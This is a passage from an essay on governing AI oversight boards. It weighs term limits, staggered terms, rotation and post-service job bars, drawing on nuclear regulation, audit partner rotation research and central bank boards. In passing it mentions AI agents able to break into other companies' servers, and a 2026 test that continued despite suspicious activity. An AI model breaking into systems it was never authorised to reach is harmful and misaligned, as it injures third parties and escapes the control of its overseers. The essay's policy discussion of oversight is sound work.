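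Time limits on inspectors cannot protect an agency whose managers are too close to the industry. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated an August 2019 meeting where industry representatives asked NRC managers to halt experiments on a type of electrical fire. A manager stopped the experiments that day. The NRC later ran them under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. An AI regulator could similarly rotate a company's inspectors every few years while the same officials kept meeting its executives.

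### Audit partners who have to hand over their clients

There are better statistics on rotation in accounting. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the partner who leads the audit of a listed American company to hand it over after at most five years, though the audit firm can stay, as Lennox explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation*. Congress hoped a new partner would look at the accounts afresh and be less attached to the client.

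Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, tested this with confidential data from the American audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), the data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. On average, audits did not get worse the longer a partner stayed, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. CPA Practice Advisor also reported some sign that misstatements increased just after a change. New partners' teams worked longer hours for lower fees at first, and firms often had the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one.

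These results do not show that the five-year limit is useless. Hardly anyone in the data could have led the same audit for more than five years, so the figures cannot show what would happen in the tenth or fifteenth year. The limit might even be why quality did not decline.

Changing the audit firm may matter more than changing the partner who leads the audit. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the issues that auditors of companies in 29 European countries listed as most important in their reports. These issues changed considerably when a company got a new audit firm, but only a little when the same firm supplied a new partner. This suggests that a firm's habits survive a change of partner, although a different list of issues is not necessarily a better one. An AI developer that used the same testing organisation every year might likewise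 learn little from a new lead tester. Changing the organisation would give a fresher look, but this is difficult when only a few organisations can do the work.

Time limits can also discourage people from learning. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven, so one partner might lead the audit for seven years and the next for only two. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) predicts that the partner with less time will put less effort into learning about the client. Similarly, someone appointed to an AI board for the last ten months of a departed member's term has less reason to learn the job. To encourage her to learn it, the board could let her serve a full term afterwards.

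### One long term or several short ones

Overseers who can seek renewal have a reason to please whoever grants it. This applies to members of the EU's scientific panel and Anthropic's trust. Limiting them to a single term would remove that reason. Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for twelve years and cannot be reappointed, and the head of the US Government Accountability Office serves a single fifteen-year term.

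A single term of about six years looks like a reasonable compromise for an AI board with power over companies. With 40 seats, 200 people would serve over thirty years, compared with 400 under three-year terms. But if members need a year to learn the job, they would spend only a sixth of their time learning instead of a third. The board would lose good members it wanted to keep, and some members might work less hard towards the end of their terms. The legislators' record suggests this decline would be modest, though legislators often plan to run for another office and may behave better for that reason.

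An audit like Athens's would help with members who do slacken. A court or a committee of the legislature could question each departing member in public about her attendance, her conflicts of interest and the reasons for her main decisions. It could withhold part of her pay until she answered. The examiners would have to judge her conduct, not whether they agreed with her, or the audit would create the same pressure as a renewal hearing. They should also be less severe than the Athenians, because few people would take a job in which an honest mistake might ruin them.

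Staggered terms keep a board from losing all its experience at once. If a board of six replaces one member a year, the other five already know the job. The UN appointed all 40 members of its AI panel to three-year terms on the same day, so in 2029 it will have to reappoint many of them or start again with new members. It could have drawn lots to give some members shorter first terms, as the US Senate did in 1789.

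Staggering also makes a board harder to take over. The seven governors of America's central bank serve fourteen-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president should get to fill only two seats in a four-year term. Presidents often fill more because governors leave early. The protection also disappears if members are easy to dismiss. NRC commissioners have staggered five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed Hanson in June 2025, with about four years left in his term.

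### Jobs after the term ends

A drawback of rotation is that it creates many more former overseers, most of whom will need another job. A member who knows she must leave in a year may start to think about who will hire her. That can easily be the company she oversees, as Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to Anthropic itself shows.

Barring former board members from joining the company for a few years would reduce this temptation. American law already bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. A bank could hold a job open for a year, so two or three years might be better for an AI board. The bar should also cover consultancy and gifts of shares, and it should apply to every company the board oversees.

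The hope of a job does not always make overseers lenient, since companies may also want to hire people who have shown that they understand the rules and can find problems. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more American bank regulators moved to private jobs in periods of intense enforcement, which would be surprising if banks mainly rewarded leniency. But a regulator could enforce the rules strictly in general and still go easy on one particular bank.

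Bars also make recruitment harder, especially when terms are short. An engineer who accepts a three-year term and a two-year bar gives up five years of very high industry pay. People with savings can afford this more easily than the hospital auditor could, although she is less likely to be offered a job at an AI company. The fairest solution is to keep paying members while the bar lasts. With 40 seats and three-year terms, about 13 people leave each year, so a two-year bar would mean paying about 27 former members at any time, or half as many with six-year terms.

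### Does experience of AI go out of date?

A nuclear plant runs for decades on much the same design, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful, but AI companies replace their models within months. Someone who joined a safety board in early 2023 would have started by learning about chatbots, and by the summer of 2026 would have had to judge agents that could break into another company's servers.

Rapid change in AI weakens the case for long service, at least for technical knowledge. Suppose a board member needs a year to learn how to assess the latest models, and that this knowledge is out of date after three years. One person serving nine years would have to learn it three times, and three people serving three years each would learn it once each, so rotation would add no training time. In practice, long-serving members would probably relearn faster than beginners, because new methods build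 on old ones, but the advantage of keeping them would still be smaller than at a power plant, where knowledge stays current for longer.

Knowledge of the company lasts longer. A member who has dealt with the same executives for five years knows which of them admit to problems and whose reassurances have turned out to be wrong. When OpenAI's staff advised in June 2026 that there was no need to stop a test despite suspicious activity, a new overseer might have accepted the advice without question, while one who had heard similar advice before an earlier accident would have asked more questions. A good written record can pass on some of this knowledge, and a three-month handover like the NRC's can pass on more.

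Long experience can also mislead. A board member who has sat through ten false alarms may dismiss the eleventh, even though it concerns a far more capable model. A newcomer has no such habit but may not know which questions to ask, so a board would benefit from having both.
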